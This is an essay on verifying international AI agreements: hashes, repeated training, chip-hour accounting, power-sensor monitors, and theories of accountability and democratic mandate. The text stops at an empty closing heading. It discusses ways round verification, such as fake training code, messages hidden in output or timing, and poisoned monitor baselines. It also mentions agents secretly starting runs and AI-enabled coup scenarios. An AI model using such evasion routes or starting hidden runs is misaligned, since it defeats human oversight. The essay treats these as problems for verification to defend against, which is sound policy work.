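The developer sends the hashes before it knows which segment the inspector will choose, so it can't prepare one honest segment and fake the rest. It also can't replace a file afterward, because the new file would have a different hash.

The comparison in the last step needs a tolerance because computers round numbers. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. AI chips do many additions in parallel and may combine them in a different order each time, so two runs of the same training can end with slightly different weights. If *w* is the developer's checkpoint and *w′* is the repeated one, the run passes when the distance |*w* − *w′*| is no more than a tolerance *ε*.

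Choosing the tolerance *ε* takes experiments. Suppose honest repeats differ by up to 0.02 and false declarations by at least 0.5. A tolerance of 0.1 would separate them, but no tolerance would work if the two ranges overlapped. Baker and colleagues cite training experiments in which the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. The facility has to compare the checkpoints themselves rather than their hashes, because even a tiny difference in the weights produces a completely different hash.

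Cankaya argues that a repeat of a model's responses to users can match the originals exactly, but the developer would have to record details such as the chip type, the software version and how many requests the chip processed together. An exact match is worth the effort because any permitted variation in the model's output lets a cheater hide a message there.

The secure facility creates another problem because neither side trusts the other's computers. According to Cankaya, arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He proposes that each side bring its own computers. Both sets receive the same files, and the facility releases a verdict only if their results match. Similarly, a glass splitter sends the tap's output to both parties, so the developer can recalculate the hashes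 and confirm that nothing else left the building.

A check can fail without anyone having cheated. If the developer cannot produce the file behind a hash, it has failed outright. If the repeated result differs, the developer may have lied, recorded a setting wrongly or had a hardware fault. If the two sets of computers produce different results, no verdict leaves the facility and an investigation begins. The parties would need to agree on how to tell faults from cheating, or a cheater could blame every failure on the equipment.

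A developer might also submit code that looks like training but only loads the expected answer. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector require a random order for the training data, check that the model has memorised the data it was most recently trained on, and examine whether the code has the structure of a training program. They acknowledge that these defences are rules of thumb and that someone may find a new way round them.

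Inspectors could use the same method to check the promise that a person approves every run. The developer would hash each permission and send the hash before the run started, so nobody could write the permission afterwards. The facility could then confirm that the permission matched the code and data without revealing any of them. But if an agent started a run in secret, there would be no hashes to check, and the inspector would have to look for unexplained computing time to find it.

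### Accounting for chip-hours

Suppose a developer with 10,000 chips, and so 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, declares the following uses:

| Use | Chip-hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 4.0 million | 55.6% |
| Serving models to users | 2.6 million | 36.1% |
| Idle | 0.3 million | 4.2% |
| Unexplained | 0.3 million | 4.2% |

The unexplained time equals about 417 chips running all month. That is too little for a large hidden run but enough for 300 jobs like the agent's. It might also have an innocent explanation, such as repairs or crashed jobs.

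The declared figures need checking too, because a developer could exaggerate a permitted job to cover a forbidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating how long the declared training should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a job achieves. Suppose a chip can do 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour and a training run needed 5.76 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40% utilisation, the run explains all 4.0 million chip-hours. If the inspector believes a competent team would have reached 45%, it explains only 3.56 million. The other 0.44 million then look suspicious, which is more than the whole gap in the original account.

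This makes utilisation the most important number in the calculation, and it is hard to estimate. Training runs commonly reach about 50%, but across all kinds of work the figure ranges from below 1% to around 90%. An inspector has good reason to assume a high figure, because a developer that ran its jobs more efficiently than assumed could secretly use the spare hours. But that would put an honest, less efficient developer under suspicion. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such a developer improve its efficiency, which would also lower its electricity bill.

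The inspector can also use sensors to check the account, either by estimating the number of operations from the power the chips used or by comparing each chip's pattern of power use with the pattern the declared job should produce. The second method is useful for checking the 0.3 million hours of idle time, because an idle chip and a chip in training draw current very differently.

### What states could verify now and in five years

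The Oxford Martin School's study found that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, but would struggle to verify agreements on AI weapons. It also concludes that research and policy work now would make later agreements cheaper and safer to verify. According to the study, serious effort could produce a working system for verifying rules on data centres within a few years. States would install simple verification hardware in their data centres and build a separate data centre, overseen by both sides, to run the checks.

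The study reaches these findings under four deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to cover even that work. A plan that works under all four assumptions should also work in easier conditions. The first assumption makes the task much harder than the one Baker and colleagues set themselves, because inspectors could not concentrate on the largest sites.

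The broad claim that many agreements are verifiable needs some care. The study rates examples from five families of agreement, and the ratings vary a great deal:

| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
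| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

States cannot yet use these methods to verify rules on data centres, and an agreement to slow AI development would fall into the same category. The agreements they could verify today mostly resemble older deals to share technology or fund a joint institution.

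### Prototypes and pilots in 2026

The newest sensor test gives some reason for optimism. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Software learned the patterns of permitted activity, which here meant answering prompts and sitting idle, and flagged anything different. It was given no examples of AI models being trained.

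Kimpson then hid 188 bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among permitted work. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. It also flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. Earlier studies had taught software to recognise training from examples. Kimpson reports that two of these, both from 2026, reached 97% and 98% accuracy, but detection in one fell to 43% against a disguise its software had not learned.

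The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate per chip, the 10,000-chip cluster would produce about 818,000 false alarms a month. That estimate rests on a single alarm, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. Inspectors could investigate only when many chips raise alarms together, which would work for a large hidden run but not for a job on a few chips.

A greater danger is that the monitor depends on the first recordings of permitted work. If inspectors forget to record the idle chip, the monitor raises an alarm almost whenever the chip is idle, so they soon notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to accept training without raising an alarm. Inspectors can test the monitor with work that they know to be training, but Kimpson found that this doesn't expose every failure, so they would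 also need to control the recording session closely. The experiment also used only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, whereas a frontier developer trains far larger models on thousands of chips at once.

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two other pilots that are testing more of the system. Amodo is combining network taps with repeated computation on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods on racks of H100 chips. That team controls the test plan and publishes its negative findings, so the company can't report only the methods that worked.

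Network taps are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would copy and hash all of a cluster's traffic. An earlier version, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), says the device would also remove signals hidden in the timing of messages, which a cheater could use to smuggle out results. It estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team.

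The demonstration by OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic used confidential computing, a technology already on sale. A chip keeps data encrypted from outsiders while a program the parties have approved works on it. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for checking commercial models, and that companies could use it at scale today. He would not trust it with state secrets, because its designers did not build it to withstand attacks by the United States or China.

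### Whether to wait for the technology

AI Frontiers says that tools able to protect secrets from hostile states "would be nice", but that an agreement should not wait for them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) partly supports this view. It says states can deploy physical inspection now, but that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

The usual reply is that a government may refuse open access or later withdraw it. In an online discussion of the AI Frontiers article, one reader objected that security agencies would resist giving up an advantage. The answer was that other states could track the chips and punish a country that refused access, as they do with nuclear enrichment plants. That might work against a weak country, but the United States and China can both retaliate.

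Privacy-preserving tools don't prevent withdrawal either, since a government can disconnect a sensor as easily as it can expel an inspector. But they limit what a rival has learned by the time an agreement ends. A year of whole-lab inspection would leave the rival with everything its inspectors learned about code and training methods, while a system of hashes and verdicts would leave it with a list of passes and failures. A government that doubts the agreement will last therefore has much less to fear from joining one that uses these tools.

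Cost could also affect the decision. Cankaya wants verification equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Although $1.2 billion is a large sum compared with current research funding, it would be only 1% of the cost of $120 billion of chips. He also argues that the equipment need not be perfect, because a state that wants to cheat and remain in the agreement has to evade every layer of verification on every attempt.

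How long to wait depends on how soon the danger arrives. Five years of development would be far too long if Amodei is right that a group of agents could cause enormous damage within six to twelve months. An agreement that had to start next year would need human inspectors, and both countries would have to accept that some secrets would leak. According to AI Frontiers, such inspections would give the two countries years to develop better tools. Under that plan, devices would gradually replace the most intrusive parts of the inspectors' work.

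The main risk in waiting is that opponents of an agreement can always point to another way of cheating that the equipment might miss. Daley describes how this happened with the nuclear test ban. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, and opponents assumed this trick would work as well as possible when they argued that nobody could verify a ban. He recommends that governments and laboratories agree on assumptions about what a cheater could do and test AI verification together before their positions harden. Scientists did this for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but their work took two decades.

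## The case that limiting power is enough

Someone has to appoint inspectors and act on what they find, whether the inspectors read a developer's logs or compare hashes in a secure facility. One view is that whoever does this need not represent the public, and that inspection is justified if it stops a developer or a state from acting unchecked. This view draws on older arguments about restraining powerful institutions, including ones that voters cannot remove.

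### Standards, information and sanctions

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, ask how anyone can restrain states, companies and international bodies without a world democracy. They define accountability as a right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they meet them, and impose sanctions if they do not. Judging requires information. In the training-run case, the standard is that a named employee approves every run above 1,000 chip-hours, and the information comes from the scheduler and the permission server. The inspector can only write a report if the parties have not agreed on a sanction.

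This definition excludes some effective restraints. In the old European balance of power, states restrained one another by threatening force, but Grant and Keohane do not call that accountability, because the states had no agreed process for judging one another's conduct. By the same reasoning, if China resumed training because it disliked an American run, that would be plain coercion. If both countries had agreed beforehand which runs were forbidden and how each could respond, the same step would be a sanction. Both sides would also have to consent to the standard and to each other's authority to apply it, but this would not require an election.

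Grant and Keohane also distinguish accountability from checks and balances, which constrain an action beforehand by requiring a second party's cooperation. Requiring an outside body to countersign each permission would be a check, while an inspector who reads the developer's records after a run is holding it to account. The prospect of inspection may deter a forbidden run. But if the run produces a dangerous model and someone copies it, a later sanction can't retrieve the copy, so an agreement covering such runs probably needs checks as well.

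People who agree that a developer should be accountable may still disagree about who is entitled to judge it. Grant and Keohane's participation model gives that role to the people affected by the decisions, while their delegation model gives it to those who entrusted the decision-maker with power. In their example, the World Bank answers to poor people in borrowing countries under the participation model and to the US Treasury Secretary under the delegation model. In a national election the two groups are largely the same, because voters both grant the power and live with the results. They would differ for an international AI inspectorate, because its member states would have created it but its mistakes could harm people in countries that never joined.

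The delegation model fits an AI developer poorly. Its shareholders delegate power to its managers, but they share the managers' interest in profit and may not object to a risk that falls on outsiders.

### Seven mechanisms in an inspection agreement

Keohane's *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* (2003) describes eight mechanisms of accountability. His later paper with Grant drops elections as irrelevant to today's global institutions and keeps the other seven. The table shows where each mechanism might fit in an AI inspection agreement.

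| Mechanism | Who holds whom to account | Feature of the agreement | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Executives, their staff | A named employee must approve each large training run | A lost promotion or job |
| Supervisory | Member states, the inspectorate | A board of states reviews how inspectors used their access | Narrower powers, or a new director |
| Fiscal | Funders, the inspectorate | Next year's money depends on a report of this year's work | A smaller budget |
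| Legal | Courts, the developer | A statute requires complete permission records | Fines or criminal penalties |
| Market | Investors and customers, the developer | The auditor publishes its verdict | Lost sales and costlier capital |
| Peer | Other developers, the developer | A mutual auditor tells them about a failed test | Less cooperation from them |
| Public reputational | The public and other states, a developer or state | A public register lists refused inspections | Lost prestige |

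The supervisory and fiscal mechanisms constrain the inspectors, which partly answers the worry that inspection creates a new unchecked power. The market, peer and reputational mechanisms depend on information reaching people outside the developer. The September accord promises the auditor's report only to a committee of the company's own board, so customers and competitors may have nothing to act on, and the accord relies mostly on the directors to discipline the staff. Publishing the scope and verdict of each audit would allow the market, peer and reputational mechanisms to work while revealing few secrets.

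The mechanisms work much better on some institutions than on others. Grant and Keohane rate the constraints on multilateral organisations as strong, because states supervise and fund them. Peer and reputational pressure are the only constraints from abroad that very powerful states consistently face. In 2003 France, Germany and Russia denied that an American attack on Iraq would be legitimate, but the United States attacked anyway. This is a serious problem for an agreement between the United States and China, the two states that are hardest for other countries to punish.

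International trade is a more hopeful precedent. Grant and Keohane find that states of roughly equal power can enforce rules on one another without a central authority, and the United States and China may be close enough to equal in power for this to work. But a government can enforce trade rules by raising a tariff a little and removing it later, while resuming an AI race is a much larger step and harder to reverse.

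### Rival ambitions and arbitrary power

The classic argument for using rivals to restrain one another is in James Madison's *The Federalist 51* (1788), a defence of the proposed US Constitution. Madison wanted each branch of government to have the means and a personal motive to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote, so that the system would not depend on officials being virtuous. He added that the members of each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the others, and should not depend on them for their pay. An inspector from a rival state meets both conditions, unlike an auditor whom the developer picks and pays.

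Madison feared that an official with an absolute veto might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. An inspector with sole power to halt any training run would pose the same risks. A more cautious agreement might let the inspector pause a run for two days, after which a second body would have to confirm the decision.

But Madison did not think rivalry was enough. He called dependence on the people the "primary" control on government and rival powers "auxiliary precautions". All the branches he wanted to set against one another ultimately drew their authority from the public. He also distrusted protecting minorities through a power independent of society, because that power might side with their oppressors. An inspectorate that answered to no electorate could do the same. *The Federalist 51* therefore supports the claim that rivals can restrain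 one another, but counts against relying on rivalry alone.

The philosopher Philip Pettit explains why unchecked power is objectionable even when its holder behaves well. On his account, people are free to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates this with a slave whose master happens to leave him alone. The slave still isn't free, because the master could start interfering at any time. Pettit calls this condition domination. In *The globalized republican ideal* (2016) he extends the idea to whole peoples, arguing that neither other states nor multinational corporations should dominate them.

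On this view, a developer with a perfect safety record could still dominate people if nobody could stop it from changing course. Inspection would therefore be worthwhile even if it found no breaches in ten years, as long as the inspectors could have exposed a breach and had it punished.

Philosophers disagree about what makes power arbitrary. On the procedural account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with Frank Lovett, power stops being arbitrary when effective rules known to everyone concerned reliably control it. For Pettit, the people concerned must control it themselves. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight without dominating her, because he is following her instructions.

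A well-policed limit on training runs would reduce domination on Lovett's account no matter who wrote the limit, but on Pettit's account only if the people living under it shared in controlling it. Pettit applies the same test to governments in *On the People's Terms*, where state coercion avoids domination to the extent that citizens share equally in controlling those in power. Someone who thinks limiting power is enough can use Pettit's account of the danger but needs a remedy closer to Lovett's.

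### The argument in four premises

The argument can be put as follows:

1. Unchecked control of frontier AI is dangerous, whoever has it.
2. Rivals have reason to expose one another.
3. Exposure backed by sanctions restrains the party that rivals expose.
4. This restraint does not depend on whether those who impose it represent the public.

If all four hold, an inspection agreement can restrain developers and states even though no electorate controls the inspectors. To conclude that this justifies the agreement, one must also judge that inspection removes more unchecked power than it gives the inspectors.

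Recent work on AI gives considerable support to the premise about danger. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them, someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others then rely on, or a few people could keep for themselves systems with superhuman skill in weapons design, strategy and hacking. The paper recommends auditing systems for secret loyalties and sharing access to frontier AI among several parties. These scenarios are forecasts about systems more capable than people, so they don't establish how likely a coup is. But the premise requires only a substantial risk, because the harm would be so hard to undo.

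Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, reaches a similar view in *All Watched Over* (2026). He argues that no single entity should be in charge of AI, whether a government, a safety-conscious company or a well-behaved AI system. He credits checks and balances for the survival of the United States, since not all its presidents have been good or brilliant. His essay is about how society distributes AI's power and does not discuss inspection agreements. He also does not treat checks as a replacement for voting, and says a model's good character can never substitute for "our democratic process".

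Rivals and colleagues have some reason to expose one another. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes a 2017 memo in which OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever warned Elon Musk against a structure that would let him "become a dictator if you chose to". But a rival who finds something damaging may copy it instead of reporting it, or may keep quiet because it is doing the same thing. Rivals may also make mistaken accusations. In 1995 Greenpeace claimed that a Shell oil installation held 5,000 tons of oil, and later admitted that this was far too high. An independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's estimate. An AI agreement would need a similar body to check accusations, since a false alarm about a training run could end the agreement.

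Mutual checks also work best when competitors have similar capabilities. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra argues that if AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months could become so large that no other company's systems could defend against the leader's. Keeping several companies level would prevent this, but close competition also increases the pressure to race, which leaves each company less time for safety work. A verified common limit on capability could ease this conflict by keeping competitors level without making them hurry.

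Exposure restrains a developer only if the sanction is large enough. Suppose a secret training run is worth $100 million to a developer, which keeps the benefit even if it is caught, and inspectors have a 40% chance of catching it. The run is worth the risk unless the sanction costs the developer more than $250 million, because 40% of $250 million is $100 million. Dismissing an engineer would cost far less than that, though losing a government contract might cost more. A state can also block inspections, as Iraq did in 1998 despite the UN Security Council's powers.

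Speed is another difficulty. Rose Hadshar, one of the three researchers who studied AI-enabled coups, told Zershaaneh Qureshi that today's checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed. A company with a vast AI workforce might get round them before a court or board could meet. This is a bigger problem for sanctions that follow an investigation than for checks that hold up a run until a second party agrees. One reader of *All Watched Over* doubted that a decentralised balance would last by itself and suggested it might need something like an immune system to audit its members. Inspectors could do this auditing, but only if they kept pace with the systems they audited.

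The premise about representation has the clearest precedents of the four. Grant and Keohane point out that the International Criminal Court can hold officials to account without public participation. In the late 1990s, unelected activists made Nike answer for conditions in its contractors' factories, although the company had not necessarily broken any law.

But restraint can still leave people without a say. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates six governance arrangements, including nuclear inspection, the voluntary commitments of AI developers, and the software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A court limited one such tool to an advisory role, and several jurisdictions have restricted or withdrawn others, but defendants still can't inspect the software or challenge its inputs, except through a general appeal. Across the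 six cases, Rost finds that legitimacy and non-domination are under strain more consistently than the ability to correct or stop a system. The ratings are one person's judgement, and Rost offers the pattern as a hypothesis. The pattern fits the argument's fourth premise, but it also suggests that people may want more from governance than restraint.

### Who could take part

This view has a practical advantage because democracies, autocracies and companies could all join the same agreement. An agreement that admitted only governments with a democratic mandate would exclude China, whose laboratories American inspectors most want to see. It would also have trouble including developers, because their managers are not elected.

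A worldwide mandate is not available either. Grant and Keohane argue that there is no global public to give one, and cite surveys in 70 countries in the 1990s in which only 15% of respondents identified mainly with their continent or the world. It is also unclear who would be entitled to vote. If being affected were enough, anyone who buys petrol could claim a say in the decisions of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. National elections don't solve the problem, because even democratic governments tend to favour their own citizens over foreigners, and an American mandate would give a Kenyan no voice in how much risk American developers may take.

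If inspection agreements include autocracies, anyone who relies on Pettit has to ask whether those states are entitled to protection from domination by other states. *The Domination of States* (2016) attributes to him the view that only representative states can validly claim this protection. The article disagrees, arguing that whoever dominates a state also dominates its people, even if the state doesn't represent them. On that argument, forcing intrusive inspection on China would wrong Chinese citizens as well as their government, so the agreement should give both sides equal rights.

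Even with equal inspection rights, a Chinese developer that cheated with official help would be less restrained than an American one, because it would have less to fear at home and nearly all the pressure on it would have to come from abroad. This is a reason to want stronger inspection rights in autocracies, though an autocracy is unlikely to grant them.

### Collusion, outsiders and bad rules

Rivals may gain more by cooperating against everyone else than by exposing one another. Developers could agree on undemanding standards, which is one reason their agreements are suspect under antitrust law, and two leading states could use safety rules to keep other countries from catching up. Grant and Keohane warn that cooperation in informal networks of officials from different governments can easily become collusion against outsiders. They consider a diverse membership necessary for restraint.

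Adding different kinds of inspector can make it harder for a developer to win them all over. If a developer had a one in five chance of winning over any given inspector, and three inspectors decided independently, its chance of winning over all three would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. If whatever won over one inspector also won over the others, the chance would stay at 20%. A third auditor from the same industry may therefore add little, while a civilian agency or a foreign evaluator could add a lot. In *Locked Down*, Leicht similarly argues that AI security arrangements should divide power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and third parties. Madison expected a large republic to contain so many interests that an unjust majority would rarely form. This protection is much weaker in frontier AI, which has only a handful of leading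 companies and two leading states.

Even honest rivals will look mainly for breaches that hurt them. A Chinese inspector has good reason to report a secret American training run, but little reason to report that a model treats American job applicants unfairly. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* argues that companies enforce their own rules when convenient and governments regulate when expedient, and calls for an independent layer of accountability that serves the public interest. Grant and Keohane admit that their own approach has a related weakness, because holding the powerful to account takes power that poor countries and their citizens often lack.

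Defenders can answer that these agreements still give outsiders some protection. If inspectors stop a model that could have attacked networks everywhere, Brazil benefits even if it never signed the agreement. Outsiders can also gain leverage by acting together. Grant and Keohane describe how poor countries refused to make trade deals unless rich ones cut their farm subsidies, and the World Trade Organization began, haltingly, to restrict those subsidies. Countries that host data centres or buy a lot of AI could similarly demand to see inspection reports. These replies work for dangers that the parties share with everyone else, but less well when the parties profit from a risk that falls on others. A country with no data centres and few customers also has little to bargain with.

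The objection about bad rules is harder to answer. Inspectors could perfectly enforce a threshold that was too high, a rule that protected the leading companies, or one that allowed needless surveillance of staff. Barak notes that Soviet spies and terrorists were real threats, but that Americans still came to regret some of the freedoms they gave up to fight them. Hadshar observes that perfect enforcement raises the standard that the rules, and the process for changing them, have to meet. People can sometimes escape a bad rule when enforcement is patchy, but good inspection prevents that.

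The best reply is that preventing unchecked power has to come first, because people can't correct a bad rule once a developer or government is strong enough to ignore them. An agreement could also expire after two years unless the parties renewed it, which would force them to reconsider the threshold. But the same parties that wrote the agreement would be renewing it, and they might be content with a rule that left others to carry the risk. Grant and Keohane also want more than restraint. They advise against reducing accountability to democratic control, but they want a system that combines delegation with participation by the people affected.

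## The case that inspection needs a democratic mandate

A limit of 1,000 chip-hours on the training runs that an agent may start without permission is partly a value judgment, though it looks technical. Suppose a developer's agents start 400 runs a month below that limit, and 360 of them would need approval under a limit of 100. If each approval takes an hour, the lower limit adds 360 hours of staff time a month and delays the work the runs were for. An engineer can calculate the added time and may be able to estimate how much danger the extra approvals would remove. But engineering can't settle whether the reduction in danger justifies the added time and delay, or how to weigh the people exposed to the danger against patients waiting for a medicine that the runs might help to find.

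Supporters of a democratic mandate hold that inspectors enforce political choices about which risks to accept, what to slow down and who bears the burden. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe a "democratic deficit" when private bodies make these choices. One of their examples is a 2021 document on bias in AI from an international standards organisation, which gives engineers a set of statistical measures. Elsewhere in the economy, judges, juries and specialist regulators decide what counts as discrimination, and they ultimately answer to democratic institutions. The safety standards that the accord's six signatories plan to write by 31 January would have the same deficit, however strictly an auditor applied them.

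Three arguments lead from here to a democratic mandate. They rest on different principles, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

### A say for the people affected

In *Beyond Individual Accountability* (2024), Bogiatzis-Gibbons adopts the principle that people who take part in an activity, use it or are affected by it should control it. People develop their abilities through joint projects and relationships, so whoever shapes the conditions for those projects shapes their lives. If people are equals, each has a claim to share in decisions about those conditions.

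Holding someone responsible afterwards may come too late. Officials in Kentucky withdrew an error-prone automated system for detecting welfare fraud, but the automation of social work and the loss of skill that came with it remained. Similarly, a fully approved training run could break no rule, leaving inspectors with nothing to report, and still produce a model that changes what millions of people do for a living.

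Bogiatzis-Gibbons concedes that the affected group is hard to define and keeps changing, and that states are very unlikely to give foreigners a vote. He settles for national bodies, with international forums that press governments to compromise, which gives a Kenyan much less say than the principle requires. The principle is easier to apply in a warehouse, where the workers an AI system tracks could help decide how managers use it.

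### Reasons the public can contest

Almost everyone in AI claims to serve the public interest. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the phrase has no agreed meaning, so the public must be able to challenge anyone who acts on a particular reading of it. People can do this through elections, courts and ombudsmen. Challenges can expose mistakes and bring in people decision-makers overlooked, but only if critics can organise, power is divided, and information comes from sources other than the AI company.

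The chip-hour limit shows why public reasons matter. If officials publish the limit and explain that small runs add little capability, a critic can reply that a developer could split a run of 40,000 chip-hours into 50 runs of 800. Officials would then have to answer her or change the rule. If they published neither, she would have no stated rule or reasoning to challenge.

In *We need to democratize AI*, Landemore and Tasioulas call the duty to give reasons deliberative accountability. They wrote after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and had to take him back within days. The board had said only that he had not been candid enough. Landemore and Tasioulas think the board gave way so easily partly because it lacked legitimacy, which they define as the authority to issue binding orders. Pressure from staff and investors could also explain the reversal, but if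 the board had explained its reasons, outsiders would at least have had a position to support.

Companies have tried consulting the public themselves. Cohen and Suzor describe how Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude, and how Meta piloted citizens' assemblies. The companies still chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Interviews with people who work in AI suggest that commercial laboratories tend to consult quickly and on narrow points, and seldom on what to build.

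### Answering to the people in whose name officials act

In *Accountability*, the legal philosopher Waldron (2014) separates two ideas that people often confuse. Forensic accountability means that a tribunal can assess someone's actions against an established norm. Agent-accountability is the duty that an agent owes to his principal, the person whose business he is carrying out. In Waldron's example, an estate agent is buying a house for a client, who can demand an account of his work, judge it on whatever basis she likes, and dismiss him even if he has broken no rule.

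If an inspector copies a company's code, a court can decide whether she broke the inspection agreement's rules on access. But if the minister who negotiated the 1,000 chip-hour limit set it far too high, she has broken no rule, so there is no case for a court to hear. Voters can still conclude that she handled their business badly and replace her.

An agent can be accountable to a principal without democracy. A medieval sheriff answered to his king because the realm was the king's business. In the Venetian republic, everyone accepted that government was public business, but ordinary Venetians had no right to demand an account of it. Waldron compares them to the beneficiaries of a trust. The trustee must serve them, but they can challenge him only in court and on terms someone else set. Waldron thinks democracy needs agent-accountability because it makes the people the active principals of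 those who govern. OpenAI's board was appointed to protect humanity's interests, but humanity was in roughly the same position as ordinary Venetians, with no right to demand an account from the board.

Waldron's reason for accountability therefore differs from Grant and Keohane's, which is concern about abuses of power. He accepts that fear of abuse is a good reason for safeguards, but he thinks an agent owes his principal an account even when the principal rightly trusts him completely. On this view, an inspectorate with a spotless record would still owe the public a report.

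The agent must also give the principal the information, rather than leave her to find it herself, and must put it in a form she can understand as far as possible. A government would fail this duty if it posted a million lines of scheduler logs, or if it didn't publish its testing framework.

Thomas Hobbes thought a ruler could not answer to "the people", because without a ruler they are only a crowd with conflicting interests. Waldron replies that once people share a political system, they develop ways of acting together that don't depend on the ruler. Officials can owe an account to individuals and groups as well as to the people as a whole. Disagreement among those they answer to is one reason for elections. Millions of voters need some way to decide whether to keep an official, just as a couple who share an estate agent need some way to decide whether to keep him.

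In practice, a civil servant accounts to a minister, the minister to parliament, and parliament to the voters. The minister and parliament have a duty to ask questions as well as a right to. Under the September accord, the auditor accounts to a committee of the company's board, and the chain doesn't include the public. A Chinese inspector would ultimately account to the government in Beijing. Waldron's argument doesn't rule out admitting her, but the American officials who did so would have to answer for it at home.

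The argument doesn't apply directly to the developer, because a private company carries out its owners' business, not the public's. A company that listens to its users offers only consumer accountability, in which the powerful recognise that the views of the people they affect matter. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, lists this as a third sense of accountability in Waldron's work. An argument that a developer owes the public more than consumer accountability must rest on the claims of those affected or on the need for contestable rules.

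### Institutions that could supply a mandate

Supporters disagree about which institution should make the choice. The table compares three.

| Institution | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | Who inspects | How the public can change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute with legislative oversight | The legislature, with an agency filling in details | A public agency | Elections, hearings, comments on draft rules |
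| Licensed private regulators | The government, which sets required outcomes | Competing private firms | Press the government to change the outcomes or revoke a licence |
| Citizens' assembly | Ordinary citizens, whom organisers usually choose by lot | An existing regulator or a new one | A later assembly reopens the question |

A statute fits Waldron's chain best, and in the United States it also gives people a way to contest rules. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that an agency revising binding requirements must publish a draft, take comments and give reasons for each change. But legislation can leave the hardest questions open. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later nobody had settled which incidents companies must report.

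Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark, who works at Anthropic, propose combining public goals with private expertise. The government would set an outcome, license several private regulators and require every developer to hire one. Developers could switch between regulators based on cost and efficiency, but a regulator that missed the government's outcome could lose its licence. In one example, the government wants high confidence that nobody outside a state could use a model to help produce biological weapons. Licensed firms would attack the model to look for weaknesses, and an expert group would judge whether their methods were good enough.

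The scheme could also work across borders without a world electorate, because each country would decide which regulators to license. But experts would regain much of the political choice, because they would decide what "high confidence" means. The market might also be too small. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three developers could not support several competing regulators, and Khan counts only about five developers at the frontier.

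Landemore and Tasioulas prefer citizens' assemblies because they think corporate boards lack legitimacy and state bureaucracies are slow. Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests how several assemblies might work together. A national citizens' assembly would set the broad purposes for which people may use AI, and successors would reconsider them at intervals. Others would cover fields such as policing or elderly care, where care-home residents, staff and managers would all have representatives. The assemblies' decisions should be binding, because otherwise a company or government could hold an assembly and ignore the result.

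He also separates weaker and stronger forms of democratic control. The weaker form covers only the state's own use of AI, which must be public, rest on specific laws and have a supervisor independent of the executive. His model for the supervisor is Taiwan's Control Yuan, a separate branch of government that audits and censures officials. The stronger form extends to private systems and gives the people affected a share in control. The weaker form would cover a government inspectorate that used AI agents to search a company's messages, but not the company's training runs.

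Even strong public control would usually cover what AI may do and where, but not what companies may build. Bogiatzis-Gibbons thinks production is hard to control because many kinds of model can be built with only coding skill and a laptop. But frontier models need thousands of chips, so an inspection agreement could give the public some control over production, which he considers rarely practical.

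### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

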